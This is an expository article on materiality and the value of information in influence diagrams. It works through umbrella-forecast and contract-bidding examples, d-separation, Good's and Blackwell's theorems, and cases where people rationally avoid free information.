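# Material Observations: When Losing Access to Information Lowers the Best Attainable Expected Utility

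## Decision problems drawn as graphs

In decision theory, an observation is material to a decision if removing it lowers the best attainable expected utility. For example, a barometer reading is material to a sailor who would stay in port if it were falling, but not to one who has to sail today. Decision analysts care whether an observation is material because tests and forecasts cost money. *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems* (Carey, Lee and Evans, 2024) gives two other reasons. A computer searching for the best policy can skip immaterial observations, which greatly shrinks the search. And if a candidate's gender is material to a recruiter's decision, the recruiter has an incentive to treat men and women differently.

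Calculating whether an observation is material requires a full model of the decision, including every probability, and these numbers are often unavailable. Much of the theory therefore uses influence diagrams, which are graphs that show only which quantities may influence which others and which of them the decision maker can observe.

### The umbrella

A woman has to decide whether to carry an umbrella. The probability of rain is 0.4. She has read a forecast but can't observe the day's weather before deciding. The forecast is right with probability a whether or not it rains, and we leave a unspecified for now. If she takes the umbrella, the day is worth 70 to her in any weather. If she leaves it, the day is worth 100 if it stays dry and 0 if it rains. Poole and Mackworth use a similar example with different numbers in their textbook on artint.info.

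The influence diagram for her problem has four nodes: the weather Q, the forecast O, the umbrella decision D and the utility U. The arrows are Q → O, Q → U, O → D and D → U. The weather and the forecast are chance nodes, meaning variables that take their values at random, with probabilities that may depend on their parents (the nodes with arrows into them). The umbrella is a decision node, which has no probabilities until the agent picks a rule for it. The utility node is the number whose expected value she wants to maximise, and it has no outgoing arrows. If a diagram has several utility nodes, the agent maximises their expected sum. The graph must also be acyclic, meaning that no path along the arrows leads from a node back to itself.

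An arrow's meaning depends on the kind of node it points to. An arrow into a chance or utility node stands for dependence, so Q → O means that the chance of a wet forecast may vary with the weather. An arrow into a decision is an information link, which means that the agent will know the value of the node it comes from before she chooses. Shachter, in *Model Building with Belief Networks and Influence Diagrams*, warns against reading these links as a list of what the choice depends on, since the agent can ignore anything she has seen. She also doesn't necessarily know everything upstream of a decision. For example, the weather is upstream of the umbrella decision, through the forecast, but she has to choose without knowing it.

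### Policies and what they attain

A decision rule for D gives, for each forecast o, the probability π(d | o) of each choice d. A policy π consists of one decision rule for every decision in the diagram, so here it is a single rule. Once she has fixed it, every variable has a probability distribution and her expected utility is

EU(π) = Σ P(q) P(o | q) π(d | o) U(q, d),

where the sum runs over all combinations of weather q, forecast o and choice d. The best she can do, her attainable expected utility, is the maximum of EU(π) over all policies π.

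Four of her policies involve no randomness, because each of the two forecasts can lead to either of two choices.

| Policy | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Always carry the umbrella | 70 |
| Never carry it | 60 |
| Carry it only after a wet forecast | 42 + 46a |
| Carry it only after a dry forecast | 88 − 46a |

The third row adds up two cases. After a wet forecast, which has probability 0.4a + 0.6(1 − a), she carries the umbrella and gets 70. After a dry forecast, she leaves it at home. A dry forecast followed by a dry day has probability 0.6a and gives her 100, and if it rains after a dry forecast, she gets nothing.

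She could also randomise. Let x be the probability that she takes the umbrella after a wet forecast, and y the probability that she takes it after a dry one. Her expected utility is then

60 + (46a − 18)x + (28 − 46a)y.

For any given a, this expression is a plane over the square of possible values of x and y, so it reaches its highest point at a corner of the square. The corners are the four policies in the table. If the forecast is no better than a coin toss (a = 0.5), the expression becomes 60 + 5x + 5y, and she should always carry the umbrella. If the forecast is perfect (a = 1), it becomes 60 + 28x − 18y, and she should follow the forecast, for an expected utility of 88.

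The same holds in diagrams with many decisions, though the argument needs one more step. Write the expected utility of a policy in general as

EU(π) = Σ [Π P(v | parents of v)] [Π π(d | what is observed at d)] × (total utility),

with the first product over the chance nodes and the second over the decisions. Hold every decision rule fixed except one. Each term of the sum now contains the remaining rule exactly once, as a factor, so expected utility is linear in that rule. For each thing the agent might observe there, the rule averages the values of the available choices, and an average cannot exceed the largest of the numbers that went into it. The agent can therefore put all the probability on a best choice and lose nothing. She then does the same at the next decision, and so on until no randomness is left. Lee and Bareinboim, in *Characterizing Optimal Mixed Policies*, state the general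 result: whatever each decision is allowed to observe, some deterministic policy is optimal.

Expected utility is linear in each decision rule when the others are held fixed, but not in all the rules jointly, because their probabilities are multiplied together. Suppose two friends have lost contact and each must pick one of two cafés, with utility 1 if they meet and 0 if they don't. The first friend's decision is D and the second's is D'. If they pick the first café with probabilities p and p', their expected utility is pp' + (1 − p)(1 − p'). When both toss a fair coin, this is 0.5, and neither can raise it by changing only their own rule. But the first friend can switch to always picking the first café without lowering expected utility. The best rule for D' is then to pick that café too, which makes them certain to meet and raises expected utility to 1.

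In *Representing and Solving Decision Problems with Limited Information*, Lauritzen and Nilsson call a policy a local maximum if changing the rule for any one decision can't improve it. As the café example shows, a local maximum can be much worse than the best policy. Soluble graphs can have poor local maxima too, but the agent can always avoid them. The decisions in a soluble graph can be ordered so that, working backward from the last, she can find a rule for each one that is best whatever rules the earlier decisions follow. Once she has a rule for the first decision, she has a best policy. For instance, if the second friend could see which café the first had picked, the best rule for D' would be to go to the same café, however the first friend chose.

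The friends toss separate coins here, as in Carey and colleagues' definition of policies. If both could see the same coin, they could coordinate, but their expected utility would still be an average over deterministic policies, so it could not exceed that of the best one.

Even deterministic policies soon become too numerous to list. An agent with one yes-or-no decision and four yes-or-no observations faces 16 possible situations and has 2¹⁶ = 65,536 deterministic policies. A fifth yes-or-no observation raises the number to about 4.3 billion. If the agent can prove that the fifth observation is immaterial, she can ignore it and consider only the original 65,536 policies.

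### One graph, many models

The umbrella diagram would look the same if rain had probability 0.1, or if she hated getting wet twice as much, because a graph contains no numbers. A model adds the possible values of each variable and a probability distribution for each chance and utility node given its parents. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt, 2022) calls such a model compatible with the graph.

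The missing arrows limit which models are compatible with the diagram. There is no arrow from D to Q, so the umbrella cannot change the weather in any compatible model. There is also none from O to U, which rules out a model in which a sunny forecast cheers her up whatever happens later. An arrow permits dependence but does not require it, so a model in which the forecaster tosses a coin each morning is still compatible, despite the arrow from weather to forecast.

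We can sometimes prove from the graph alone that an observation is immaterial in every compatible model. The most we can prove about materiality is that the observation is material in some compatible model, because every graph is also compatible with a model in which utility is constant and the agent's decisions make no difference.

### Which variables carry information about which

An observation helps with a decision only if it carries information about something the decision maker cares about, so the graphical proofs need a way to tell from the arrows whether variables are independent. The standard test is d-separation, which Carey and colleagues credit to Verma and Pearl (1988). It checks the paths between two variables, where a path may follow arrows in either direction. At each intermediate node on a path, the arrows form one of three patterns.

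In a chain, X → W → Y, information flows from X to Y through W until somebody observes W. Shachter gives the example of a share price yesterday, today and tomorrow, with arrows only from one day to the next. Yesterday's price helps predict tomorrow's, but in this model it adds nothing for someone who already knows today's.

In a fork, X ← W → Y, W is a common cause of X and Y. For example, W could be the bias of a coin that lands heads with probability either 0.9 or 0.1, each equally likely, and X and Y the results of two spins. Before the first spin, the probability of heads on the second is 0.5. If the first lands heads, it rises to 0.82, because the coin probably favours heads. Anyone who already knows the coin's bias learns nothing about the second spin from the first.

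The third pattern, X → W ← Y, is a collider. Unlike in the first two patterns, observing W can make independent causes X and Y dependent. For example, someone tosses two fair coins, and a light comes on only when they match. The coins are independent, so seeing the first land heads doesn't help anyone guess the second. But anyone who sees that the light is on can infer the second coin from the first with certainty. Observing a descendant of the collider can have a weaker form of the same effect. If a friend watches the light and reports its state correctly nine times in ten, then after a report that it is on, a head on the first coin makes a head on the second 90% likely.

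A set of observed variables S blocks a path if the path contains a chain or fork whose middle node is in S, or a collider that is not in S and has no descendants in S. If S blocks every path between X and Y, S d-separates them, and X and Y are therefore independent given S in every compatible model, whichever policy the agent follows.

Variables that are not d-separated can still be independent. An arrow runs from the first coin to the light, so no set of variables d-separates them, but with fair coins the light comes on half the time whatever the first coin shows. This independence depends on the coins' exact probabilities. If the second coin lands heads 70% of the time, the light comes on with probability 0.7 after a head on the first coin and 0.3 after a tail.

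In the umbrella diagram, two paths connect the forecast with the utility. The chain O → D → U runs through her choice, and fixing that choice blocks it. The fork O ← Q → U stays open as long as the weather is unknown, so even after she has decided whether to take the umbrella, the forecast may still contain information about how well the day will turn out. If she also knew the weather, both paths would be blocked, and the forecast would add no information about her utility.

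### Exclusive-or

The matching coins example uses an operation called exclusive-or, which appears in many of the later proofs. A bit is a variable that equals 0 or 1. The exclusive-or of two bits, written x ⊕ y, is 1 if they differ and 0 if they are the same. With heads as 1 and tails as 0, the light is on exactly when the exclusive-or of the two coins is 0. On strings of bits, the operation works position by position, so 01 ⊕ 11 = 10.

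XORing a bit x with the same bit y twice returns x, since (x ⊕ y) ⊕ y = x. If y is a fair coin toss independent of x, then x ⊕ y is also a fair coin toss, whatever the value of x. Someone who sees only x ⊕ y or only y therefore learns nothing about x, but someone who sees both can recover it exactly. This helps show that a graph allows an observation to be material, because one can build a compatible model that splits a valuable bit into two such pieces, so that the agent needs the observation to recover the bit.

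### Where the diagrams come from, and whether the arrows must be causal

Howard and Matheson (2005), who invented influence diagrams, date them to the mid-1970s in a retrospective. Their founding paper, *Influence Diagrams* (Howard and Matheson, 2005), circulated as a technical report from 1981. Horvitz (2005) recalls in *From the Guest Editor* that readers had to track down copies until the journal *Decision Analysis* printed it.

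The early diagrams assumed "no forgetting", meaning that at each decision the agent remembers all her earlier decisions and everything she knew when she made them. Lauritzen and Nilsson dropped the assumption in 2001. In their example, a vet tests a pig for a disease once a month, and each time the breeder must decide whether to pay for an injection. The breeder keeps no records, so he knows only the current result. In their limited-memory influence diagrams, a variable has an arrow into a decision exactly when the agent knows its value at that decision, so no arrow runs from last month's test to this month's decision. The diagrams can also represent a team whose members share a goal but not all their information. In *Evaluating Influence Diagrams using LIMIDs* (2013, originally from 2000), Nilsson and Lauritzen used them to remove links that the agent does not need. Later work on materiality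 has largely kept this convention for arrows, and the remaining sections follow it.

For most questions about materiality, the arrows don't have to represent causes, although those leaving a decision must correctly show what the agent's choice can affect. One could reverse the arrow between weather and forecast by specifying first how often each forecast appears and then the chance of rain given each. The probabilities and the value of every policy would stay the same. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) note in *Agent Incentives* that their results on materiality and the value of information do not need a causal diagram. Their later results do need one, and concern which causes an optimal decision must respond to, including causes the agent never observes directly. Lee and Bareinboim need causal arrows too, because they also ask which variables an agent should control and which it should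 leave alone, and a diagram with the weather and forecast reversed would wrongly imply that changing the forecast could stop the rain.

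## What makes an observation material

To find out whether the forecast is material to the umbrella decision, erase the arrow O → D, work out the best the woman can do without it, and compare that with the best she could do before. In general, the value of information of an observation O for a decision D is

VoI(O, D) = max EU(π) − max EU(π₋),

where π ranges over all policies in the original model and π₋ over the policies that remain possible without the link O → D. The observation is material for D if this difference is greater than zero, and immaterial if it is zero. Carey and colleagues give a very simple example, in which someone wins 1 for calling a fair coin correctly. If she can see the coin, she can be sure of winning. If she can't, her expected winnings are 0.5 whatever she does, so seeing the coin is worth 0.5.

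Erasing the link leaves all the probabilities and utilities the same, and every other decision keeps its observations. But the agent may revise her whole policy, including her rules for the other decisions, and this can make up for the loss. For example, suppose the second of the two friends who have to pick the same café can see which one the first has picked. If the first friend tosses a coin, this observation is very useful to the second, who would otherwise have only an even chance of finding him. Yet its value of information is zero, because without it they can both always go to one particular café and still be certain to meet.

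### From clairvoyants to arrows

Howard, one of the two inventors of influence diagrams, worked out the value of information in 1966, before the diagrams existed. Howard and Matheson (1984) reprinted his article in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*. Engineers had tried to apply Shannon's information theory to problems outside communications, mostly without success. Howard thought this was because Shannon's measure depends only on probabilities. If losing all your money on the stock market is as likely as having whale steak for supper, then news of either contains the same amount of information. Howard wanted a measure that also accounted for the consequences.

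His example is a company bidding for a contract. The cost of the work is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the lowest rival bid anything from 0 to 2. The company gets the contract if it bids less than the lowest rival, and its profit is then its bid minus its cost. If it bids b (between 0 and 2), it wins with probability 1 − b/2, and its average profit when it wins is b − 1/2. Its best bid is therefore 5/4, which gives an expected profit of 27/96.

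Howard then imagined a clairvoyant who offers to reveal one of the unknowns before the company bids. If the company knew its cost, its expected profit would rise to 28/96. If it knew the lowest rival bid, it could bid just below it whenever the contract was worth having, and its expected profit would double to 54/96. Knowing the lowest rival bid is therefore worth 27 times as much as knowing its own cost. These increases in expected profit are also upper limits on the value of real investigations, since no investigation could reveal more about either unknown than the clairvoyant would.

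In an influence diagram, consulting a clairvoyant means adding an arrow into a decision. In *Myopic Value of Information in Influence Diagrams* (2013, originally 1997), Dittmer and Jensen describe the value of information as the difference in expected value between two models that differ only in the sequence of observations and decisions. Shachter builds on their work in *Efficient Value of Information Computation* (2013, originally 1999). He warns that converting both expected utilities into money and subtracting only approximates the information's monetary value.

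In *Decisions and Dependence in Influence Diagrams*, Shachter (2016) uses "materiality" for whether observing other variables before a decision affects the choice and so improves it. Shachter distinguishes this from responsiveness, which is whether the choice affects another variable. In the umbrella problem, the decision maker's utility is responsive to her decision and the weather is not, although the weather would be very material if she could see it.

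Everitt and colleagues credit Shachter with the definition of materiality, which they state in terms of removing a link from a diagram with one decision. Carey and colleagues apply the same test to diagrams with several decisions. In his Oxford thesis, *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (2024), Carey also describes a material observation as one that the agent must take into account to decide optimally. This description is equivalent to the definition, and the proof of the equivalence also shows that the value of information is never negative.

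### Variables the agent can't yet see

The woman cannot see the day's weather before she decides, so the model has no link from Q to D to remove. Everitt and colleagues handle such cases by adding the link first and then testing whether the variable is material in the new model. Adding the link requires no new probabilities and only gives the agent more policies to choose from.

The method doesn't work for variables that the decision can affect, because an arrow from such a variable back to the decision would complete a cycle. Shachter's chapter on model building gives the example of a patient with suspected herpes encephalitis who has to decide whether to take a drug with serious side effects. She can ask how much it would help to know whether she has the disease, but not how much it would help to know whether she will recover, because her recovery depends partly on her decision.

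Shachter's remedy is to move the uncertainty into variables that the decision doesn't affect. The patient's diagram would then have one node for whether she would recover with the drug and another for whether she would recover without it. These two facts and her choice determine whether she recovers. Both facts are settled before she chooses, even if nobody knows them, so she can put a value on learning either one.

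### Why the value is never negative

Suppose the agent has a policy that she can follow without seeing O at D. Its rule for D gives probabilities π₋(d | s), where s stands for everything else she observes there. If she gains access to O, she can use the rule

π(d | o, s) = π₋(d | s) for every value o,

which makes the same choices with the same probabilities and ignores what O turns out to be. If she leaves her other rules as they were, every outcome is exactly as likely as before, and so her expected utility is the same. Every policy available without the link is therefore still available with it. Adding more policies to a set can't lower the maximum, so the value of information is at least zero.

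The same argument shows why Carey's description agrees with the definition. The policies available without the link correspond exactly to those that ignore O at D, so the best expected utility attainable without the link equals the best attainable while ignoring O there. If some optimal policy ignores O at D, this equals the overall maximum and O is immaterial. If every optimal policy uses O at D, ignoring it lowers the best attainable expected utility, so O is material.

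The result is about expected utility, so an observation can still leave an agent worse off on a particular day. Suppose the forecast is right 80% of the time and the woman follows it. On 8% of days, it rains after a dry forecast and she gets 0. She would have got 70 on those days if she had never looked at a forecast and always carried her umbrella.

Howard found the same with perfect information in a 1967 sequel, which Howard and Matheson also reprinted. A company that knows its cost c should bid 1 + c/2. If c is 0.9, it bids 1.45, whereas a company that didn't know its cost would bid 1.25. If the lowest rival bid is 1.3, the informed company loses a contract that the uninformed one would have won at a profit of 0.35. Knowing its cost still raises the company's expected profit, because on average it gains more from better bids than it loses in cases like this.

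The proof assumes that the observation is free and that the agent can ignore it. Good's theorem, about whether to gather free evidence before acting, is closely related.

### What the forecast is worth

With no information, the woman can get an expected utility of 70 by always carrying the umbrella. Seeing the weather would be as good as a perfect forecast, which gives her 88, so it would raise her expected utility by 18.

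With a forecast that is right with probability a, she gets 42 + 46a by following it, 88 − 46a by doing the opposite and 70 by ignoring it. The value of the forecast is the best of these minus 70:

VoI(O, D) = max(0, 46a − 28, 18 − 46a).

The second term is positive when a is greater than 28/46 (about 0.609), so she should then follow the forecast. The third is positive when a is less than 18/46 (about 0.391). A forecast this inaccurate is also material, because it is wrong often enough that she gains by doing the opposite. Between the two thresholds, the forecast is immaterial.

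The same thresholds follow from what she believes after reading the forecast. If she thinks the probability of rain is r, leaving the umbrella at home gives her 100(1 − r) on average, and carrying it gives her 70. She should leave it only if r is below 0.3. Before she reads the forecast, r is 0.4, so the forecast can help her only if one of its two possible messages brings r below 0.3.

| What she sees | Chance of rain after "wet" | Chance of rain after "dry" | Best expected utility | Value of information |
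|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.40 | 0.40 | 70 | 0 |
| 60% accurate forecast | 0.50 | 0.31 | 70 | 0 |
| 80% accurate forecast | 0.73 | 0.14 | 78.8 | 8.8 |
| The weather itself | 1 | 0 | 88 | 18 |

The 60%-accurate forecast raises her probability of rain from 0.4 to 0.5 or lowers it to 0.31, which would be useful to a bookmaker taking bets on rain. But even after a dry forecast, rain is just likely enough that she should take the umbrella. If she followed the forecast, her expected utility would be 69.6, slightly less than if she ignored it.

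The same forecast could be material to someone with slightly different preferences. Suppose another woman dislikes carrying an umbrella more, so a day with one is worth only 65 to her. She should leave it at home whenever the probability of rain is below 0.35, and a dry forecast brings the probability below that threshold. Following the 60% forecast gives her 67.2, against 65 if she always carries the umbrella, so the forecast is worth 2.2.

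### Using an immaterial observation

If an observation is immaterial, some optimal policy ignores it, but other optimal policies may use it. If the forecast's accuracy is exactly 28/46, the woman gets 70 on average by following it and 70 by always carrying her umbrella, so both policies are optimal. Even if we watch her follow the forecast every day for a year and know that her policy is optimal, we can't conclude that the forecast is material.

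This is why materiality is defined by comparing attainable utilities, not by whether the observation changes what the agent does. Shachter describes a material observation as one that affects the choice and thereby improves it. In a tie like this one, the forecast can affect her choice without improving it, so it isn't material.

Ties matter in the recruitment example too. Carey and colleagues point out that if a candidate's gender is immaterial, the recruiter doesn't need to treat men and women differently to perform optimally. She then has no incentive to discriminate, but she still might. For instance, if two candidates are equally likely to be hired, she could always put forward the man without worsening her results.

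When an observation is material, every optimal policy uses it. Everitt and colleagues therefore see two ways to extend the idea to variables that the agent doesn't observe. The first is to ask which of these variables would be useful to know, which leads to the value of information. The second is to ask which of them influence every optimal decision, which leads to what they call a response incentive.

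### Substitutes and complements

Whether an observation is material also depends on what else the agent can see. Suppose the woman has two identical sensors by the door, either of which lets her know with certainty whether it will rain. If she loses one, she can read the other and her expected utility stays at 88, so each sensor is immaterial. If she loses both, it falls to 70. So after discarding one immaterial observation, she has to test the others again before discarding any more.

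Less reliable instruments can be partial substitutes. Suppose she reads two forecasts, each right 80% of the time, whose errors are independent given the weather. If they disagree, they cancel out and the probability of rain stays at 0.4, so she should take the umbrella. She should leave it at home only when both forecasts are for dry weather, which gives her 80.4 on average. One forecast alone is worth 8.8 and the two together are worth 10.4, so the second adds only 1.6.

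If both forecasts are only 60% accurate, either one would be worthless alone, because a single dry forecast leaves the probability of rain at 0.31, and she would still take the umbrella. But two dry forecasts lower it to 0.23, and she can then leave the umbrella at home. Her expected utility with both forecasts is 72, so together they are worth 2. Each is now material, since losing either one would return her expected utility to 70.

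| Accuracy of each forecast | Value of one alone | Value of both together | What the second adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 80% | 8.8 | 10.4 | 1.6 |
| 100% | 18 | 18 | 0 |

All three rows have the same influence diagram, so whether two observations are substitutes or complements depends on the numbers and can't be determined from the graph alone.

The two matching coins are a more extreme case of complements. If someone could bet on whether the coins match, seeing one would be worthless to her unless she also saw the other.

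Howard's two kinds of clairvoyance are complements as well. Knowing the cost alone is worth 1/96 and knowing the lowest rival bid alone is worth 27/96, but knowing both is worth 29/96. Knowing the cost is therefore worth 2/96 to a company that already knows the lowest rival bid, twice what it is worth to one that doesn't. A company that knows only the lowest rival bid will sometimes win a contract that costs more than it pays, and knowing its own cost lets it avoid these contracts.

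### One observation, several decisions

An observation may be available at several decisions, but the definition removes it from only one at a time. Suppose two colleagues share an office heater that runs if either switches it on. Each can see a thermometer but not what the other has done. Half of all days are cold, and their shared utility is 1 if the heater runs on a cold day or stays off on a warm one, and 0 otherwise.

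If the first colleague can no longer see the thermometer, she can leave the heater alone and let the second control it. Their expected utility is still 1, so the thermometer is immaterial to her decision. By the same reasoning, it is immaterial to his. But if neither of them can see it, their expected utility can't exceed 0.5. We therefore have to specify the decision when we call the thermometer immaterial.

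The older literature treated an observation that bears on several decisions differently. Under the no-forgetting assumption, a patient who learns a test result before choosing a treatment still knows it when she later chooses her follow-up care. Shachter's value for observing something before an early decision therefore includes any help the observation gives with later decisions.

We can separate the result's value for the treatment decision from its value for the follow-up decision by removing one link at a time. We find its value for the treatment decision alone by supposing that she learns it after choosing the treatment but before choosing the follow-up. We find its value for the follow-up alone by supposing that she knew it when she chose the treatment but has since forgotten it. The no-forgetting assumption rules out such forgetting, but a limited-memory influence diagram can represent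 it.

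## When an agent would pay for information, and when it would avoid it

### Tests with a price

Suppose the woman can buy an 80%-accurate forecast. She first decides whether to buy it (D), and then whether to take her umbrella (D'). The observation O gains an extra value, "no forecast", for when she doesn't buy. An arrow from D to O shows that what she sees depends on whether she buys, and an arrow from D to U shows that buying costs her something.

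If her utility is linear in money, we can express the price c in units of utility and subtract it. Without a forecast she can get 70. If she buys one and follows it, she gets 78.8 − c. She should buy if c is less than 8.8, which is the forecast's value when it is free. In this larger model, the link O → D' has a value of max(0, 8.8 − c). A forecast that would be material if it were free is immaterial at a price of 9, because she would not buy it.

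The cost of information can also vary with the state of the world. When it does, Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, subtracts the cost in each state before taking the expectation. He treats time similarly. Someone who could look out of the window, check a weather app or make a sandwich should compare the expected utilities of all three, since choosing one means giving up the chance to do the others.

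When utility isn't linear in money, the highest acceptable price takes more work to find. Imagine someone whose utility is the square root of her money. She can either accept 36 or take a gamble that pays 100 if a fair coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. The 36 gives her a utility of 6, and the gamble gives her 5 on average. If she could see the coin first, she would gamble only on heads and get 8 on average, so seeing it is worth 2 units of utility. The most she should pay is the price p that solves

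½√(100 − p) + ½√(36 − p) = 6,

which is about 24.9. Shachter's warning about converting expected utilities into money applies here. Utilities of 6 and 8 correspond to sure amounts of 36 and 64, and the difference of 28 is more than she should pay.

Buying tests one at a time can save money. Two independent forecasts that are each 60% accurate are worthless alone but together are worth 2 to the woman with the umbrella. If each costs 1.2, the pair costs 2.4, more than it is worth. But she can buy one and stop if it predicts rain, since a second forecast could then at most lower the probability of rain back to 0.4, and she would still carry the umbrella. She buys the second only if the first predicts dry weather, which has probability 0.52, so on average she pays 1.2 × 1.52, or about 1.82, for information worth 2. She would not have bought the first forecast if she had judged it without considering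 the second.

### Good's theorem

The philosopher A. J. Ayer had asked why anyone should prefer probabilities based on more evidence to those based on less. The statistician I. J. Good replied in a 1967 note, *On the Principle of Total Evidence*. He proved that making a free observation before choosing gives at least as high an expected utility as choosing without it. The expected utility is strictly higher unless some single choice would be best whatever the agent might see.

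To prove it, write

g(o, d) = Σ P(q) P(o | q) U(q, d),

where the sum runs over the states q. This is the part of the expected utility of d that comes from the cases in which the agent would observe o. An agent who chooses now must pick one d for all these cases and gets max_d Σ_o g(o, d). An agent who has observed o uses Bayes' rule to update her probabilities, and the expected utility of d becomes g(o, d)/P(o). Dividing by P(o) doesn't change which choice is best, so before looking she expects Σ_o max_d g(o, d). For every o, the largest g(o, d) is at least as large as the value for the choice she would have made without looking. Adding up over o gives the theorem. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, describes the proof as a change in the order of two operations, the sum and the maximum.

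For the 80%-accurate forecast, the terms are as follows.

| | Carry the umbrella | Leave it | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wet forecast | 30.8 | 12 | 30.8 |
| Dry forecast | 39.2 | 48 | 48 |
| Total | 70 | 60 | 78.8 |

Pettigrew credits this result to Janina Hosiasson, who published it in 1931, before Good proved it. Skyrms describes two manuscript pages from the 1920s in which Frank Ramsey sketched a version of it.

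Ramsey's argument was geometric. The best expected utility the woman can get, given her probability of rain r, is max(70, 100(1 − r)). The graph of this function slopes down from 100 to 70 at r = 0.3 and is flat from there on. It is convex, which means that a straight line between any two of its points never passes below it. The 80% forecast moves r from 0.4 to either 0.73 or 0.14, and the average of these, weighted by how likely each is, is still 0.4. Since the graph is convex, its average height at the two new points, weighted the same way, can't be lower than its height at 0.4. Here the average height is 78.8, and the height at 0.4 is 70.

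This version of the argument doesn't require the agent to learn anything she could put into words. She might just get a better look at the sky, for example. Skyrms shows that it is enough for her to trust the coming change in her beliefs. She trusts it if her probability for a claim now, supposing that she will later give it probability x, is also x.

The theorem has several other assumptions, which Skyrms illustrates with examples. Looking must leave the world as it was. This fails in an Abbott and Costello film when Costello, who has to keep a match dry, lights it to make sure that it is. The agent must also be certain that she will update correctly and then choose the best act by her new beliefs. The probabilities of the states must not depend on which act she is considering.

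The theorem also assumes that the agent will eventually choose. Skyrms imagines someone who can always get more free information and can put off her decision for any finite time. If she accepted every offer, she would never act.

### Comparing two sources

When an agent can make only one of two free observations, the choice is sometimes obvious. Pettigrew's example is a choice between learning the temperature in Baltimore and learning the temperatures in both Baltimore and Boston. Learning both can't be worse, whatever decision she faces, because it includes learning the temperature in Baltimore.

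In work that began with a 1951 paper, *Comparison of Experiments*, David Blackwell found exactly when one source is at least as valuable as another in every decision problem. Let O and O' be two sources of information about Q, each with finitely many values. By Blackwell's theorem, O is at least as valuable as O' for all prior probabilities, all sets of choices and all utilities U(q, d) if and only if there are probabilities G(o' | o) such that

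P(o' | q) = Σ P(o | q) G(o' | o) for every q and o',

where the sum runs over the values o. In other words, someone who sees O could produce a perfect imitation of O' by adding noise, without knowing anything more about Q. Economists call O' a garbling of O. For example, someone with an 80%-accurate forecast can imitate a 60%-accurate one by reversing it a third of the time.

If O' is a garbling of O, an agent with O can do at least as well as she would with O', because she can generate an imitation of O' and act on that. If O' isn't a garbling of O, there is a decision problem in which she does better with O'. Her task in this problem is to announce one of the values of O'. Each way of using O gives a table of how likely each announcement is in each state, and these tables form a closed convex set. The table from announcing the observed value of O' lies outside this set, so some linear scoring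 rule gives it a higher score than any table inside. If all states are equally likely and the coefficients of that rule are the utilities, the agent has higher expected utility with O' than with O.

Many sources can't be ranked this way. Suppose one forecaster predicts rain before every wet day but also before half of all dry days. Another never predicts rain before a dry day but fails to predict it before half of all wet days. The first is worth 9 to the woman, because a dry forecast lets her leave her umbrella at home without risk, and the second is worth only 4. If a day with an umbrella were worth 50 to her instead of 70, she would leave the umbrella at home by default and would mainly want to know when rain was certain. The first forecaster would then be worth 5 to her and the second 10.

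A diagram can sometimes show that one source is a garbling of another. If the only arrow into O' comes from O, as when a newspaper reprints a forecast with misprints, O' can never be a better source than O about the weather. But garbling depends only on probabilities, so one forecaster's reports can be a garbling of another's even if the two forecasters have never heard of each other.

### Policies and later choices

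The value of information is defined by comparing whole policies, each chosen before the agent observes anything, with the rest of the model held fixed. It can't be negative, because the agent can ignore the observation. This holds even if the agent scores policies by something other than expected utility, since having more policies to choose from can't lower the best score.

Good's theorem goes further, because it concerns an agent who looks first and then does whatever seems best to her at the time. If she maximises expected utility, she does as well this way as by fixing the best policy in advance. Each possible observation contributes a separate term to a policy's expected utility, so the best policy's choice for an observation is also the one she will want to make after seeing it.

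An agent can therefore have reason to avoid free information if looking would change something else in the model, or if she expects that after looking she won't follow the policy that now seems best to her. Most known cases of rational avoidance fit one of these two descriptions.

### When looking changes the situation

Costello would have done better not to test his match, but only because testing burned it, not because of what he learned. An influence diagram would show the test as an earlier decision with an arrow to the state of the match.

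Knowledge can also be unpleasant in itself. Suppose someone has a 10% chance of carrying an incurable disease that will not affect her for years. The next few years are worth 100 to her if she doesn't know, 102 if she learns that she is healthy and 50 if she learns that she is ill. If no decision of hers depends on the result, taking a free test lowers her expected utility from 100 to 96.8. Here too the diagram needs a further arrow, from what she learns to her utility, because a bad result would fill her with dread even if she had planned to ignore it.

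The economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out in 1971 that public news can make people worse off by destroying their opportunities to insure each other. For example, suppose two people each have a utility equal to the square root of their money, and exactly one of them, with equal chances, will receive 100. If they agree to split the money, each is sure of 50, which gives a utility of about 7.07. But if somebody announces the winner before they agree, the winner has no reason to share, so each person's expected utility before the announcement is ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5. A certain 25 also gives a utility of 5, so each would pay up to half of her 50 to delay the news until they had signed.

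The news does harm here because both of them hear it. If one of them learned the result in secret, she would refuse to share when she was about to win and agree when she wasn't, which would raise her expected utility to about 8.54. But if the other person knew she had been told, he would realise that she would agree to share only when she was getting nothing. He would turn her down, and her expected utility would fall back to 5.

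Each person's model includes the other's behaviour. The definition of the value of information holds that behaviour fixed, but a public announcement can change it. If the two were a team that could commit to a joint policy, the news could not hurt them, because they could agree in advance to share whatever they heard. In practice, they would do this by signing the contract before the announcement.

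### Distrust of a later self

A person's future self can create the same kind of problem. Tomorrow a friend will offer a man a cigarette that would give him 4 units of pleasure and, years later, either 5 or 15 units of harm, with equal probability. Today he gives pleasure and harm equal weight, so he would rather refuse in either case. But he knows that tomorrow he will count the distant harm at half its size. If he learns nothing more by then, he will count the expected harm of 10 as 5, which is still more than the pleasure, and he will refuse.

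Tonight he could read a study that reveals which figure is right. If the harm is 15, he will refuse as before. If it is 5, he will count it as 2.5 tomorrow and smoke, for a net loss of 1 by today's standards. Reading the study lowers his expected utility by 0.5, so he is better off not reading it. Juan Carrillo and Thomas Mariotti analysed this kind of self-discipline in *Strategic Ignorance as a Self-Disciplining Device* (2000).

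Such a man shouldn't avoid all information. If the lower figure were 2 rather than 5, today's self would also want to smoke on learning it, and the study would be worth 1 to him. He could also read the original study without loss if he first committed himself not to smoke, for instance by promising his wife a large sum if he does.

The future self may also have distorted beliefs. Skyrms gives the example of Ulysses, who expects the sirens' song to make him believe the rocks are safe. He doesn't now think the rocks would be safe if he came to believe it, so he doesn't trust his later beliefs in the way the theorem requires. He takes precautions to avoid hearing the song and to prevent himself from acting on it if he does.

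Neth argues in *Rational Aversion to Information* that an agent who is merely uncertain whether she will update correctly can be rationally required to turn down free and relevant information. He thinks there are good reasons for such uncertainty.

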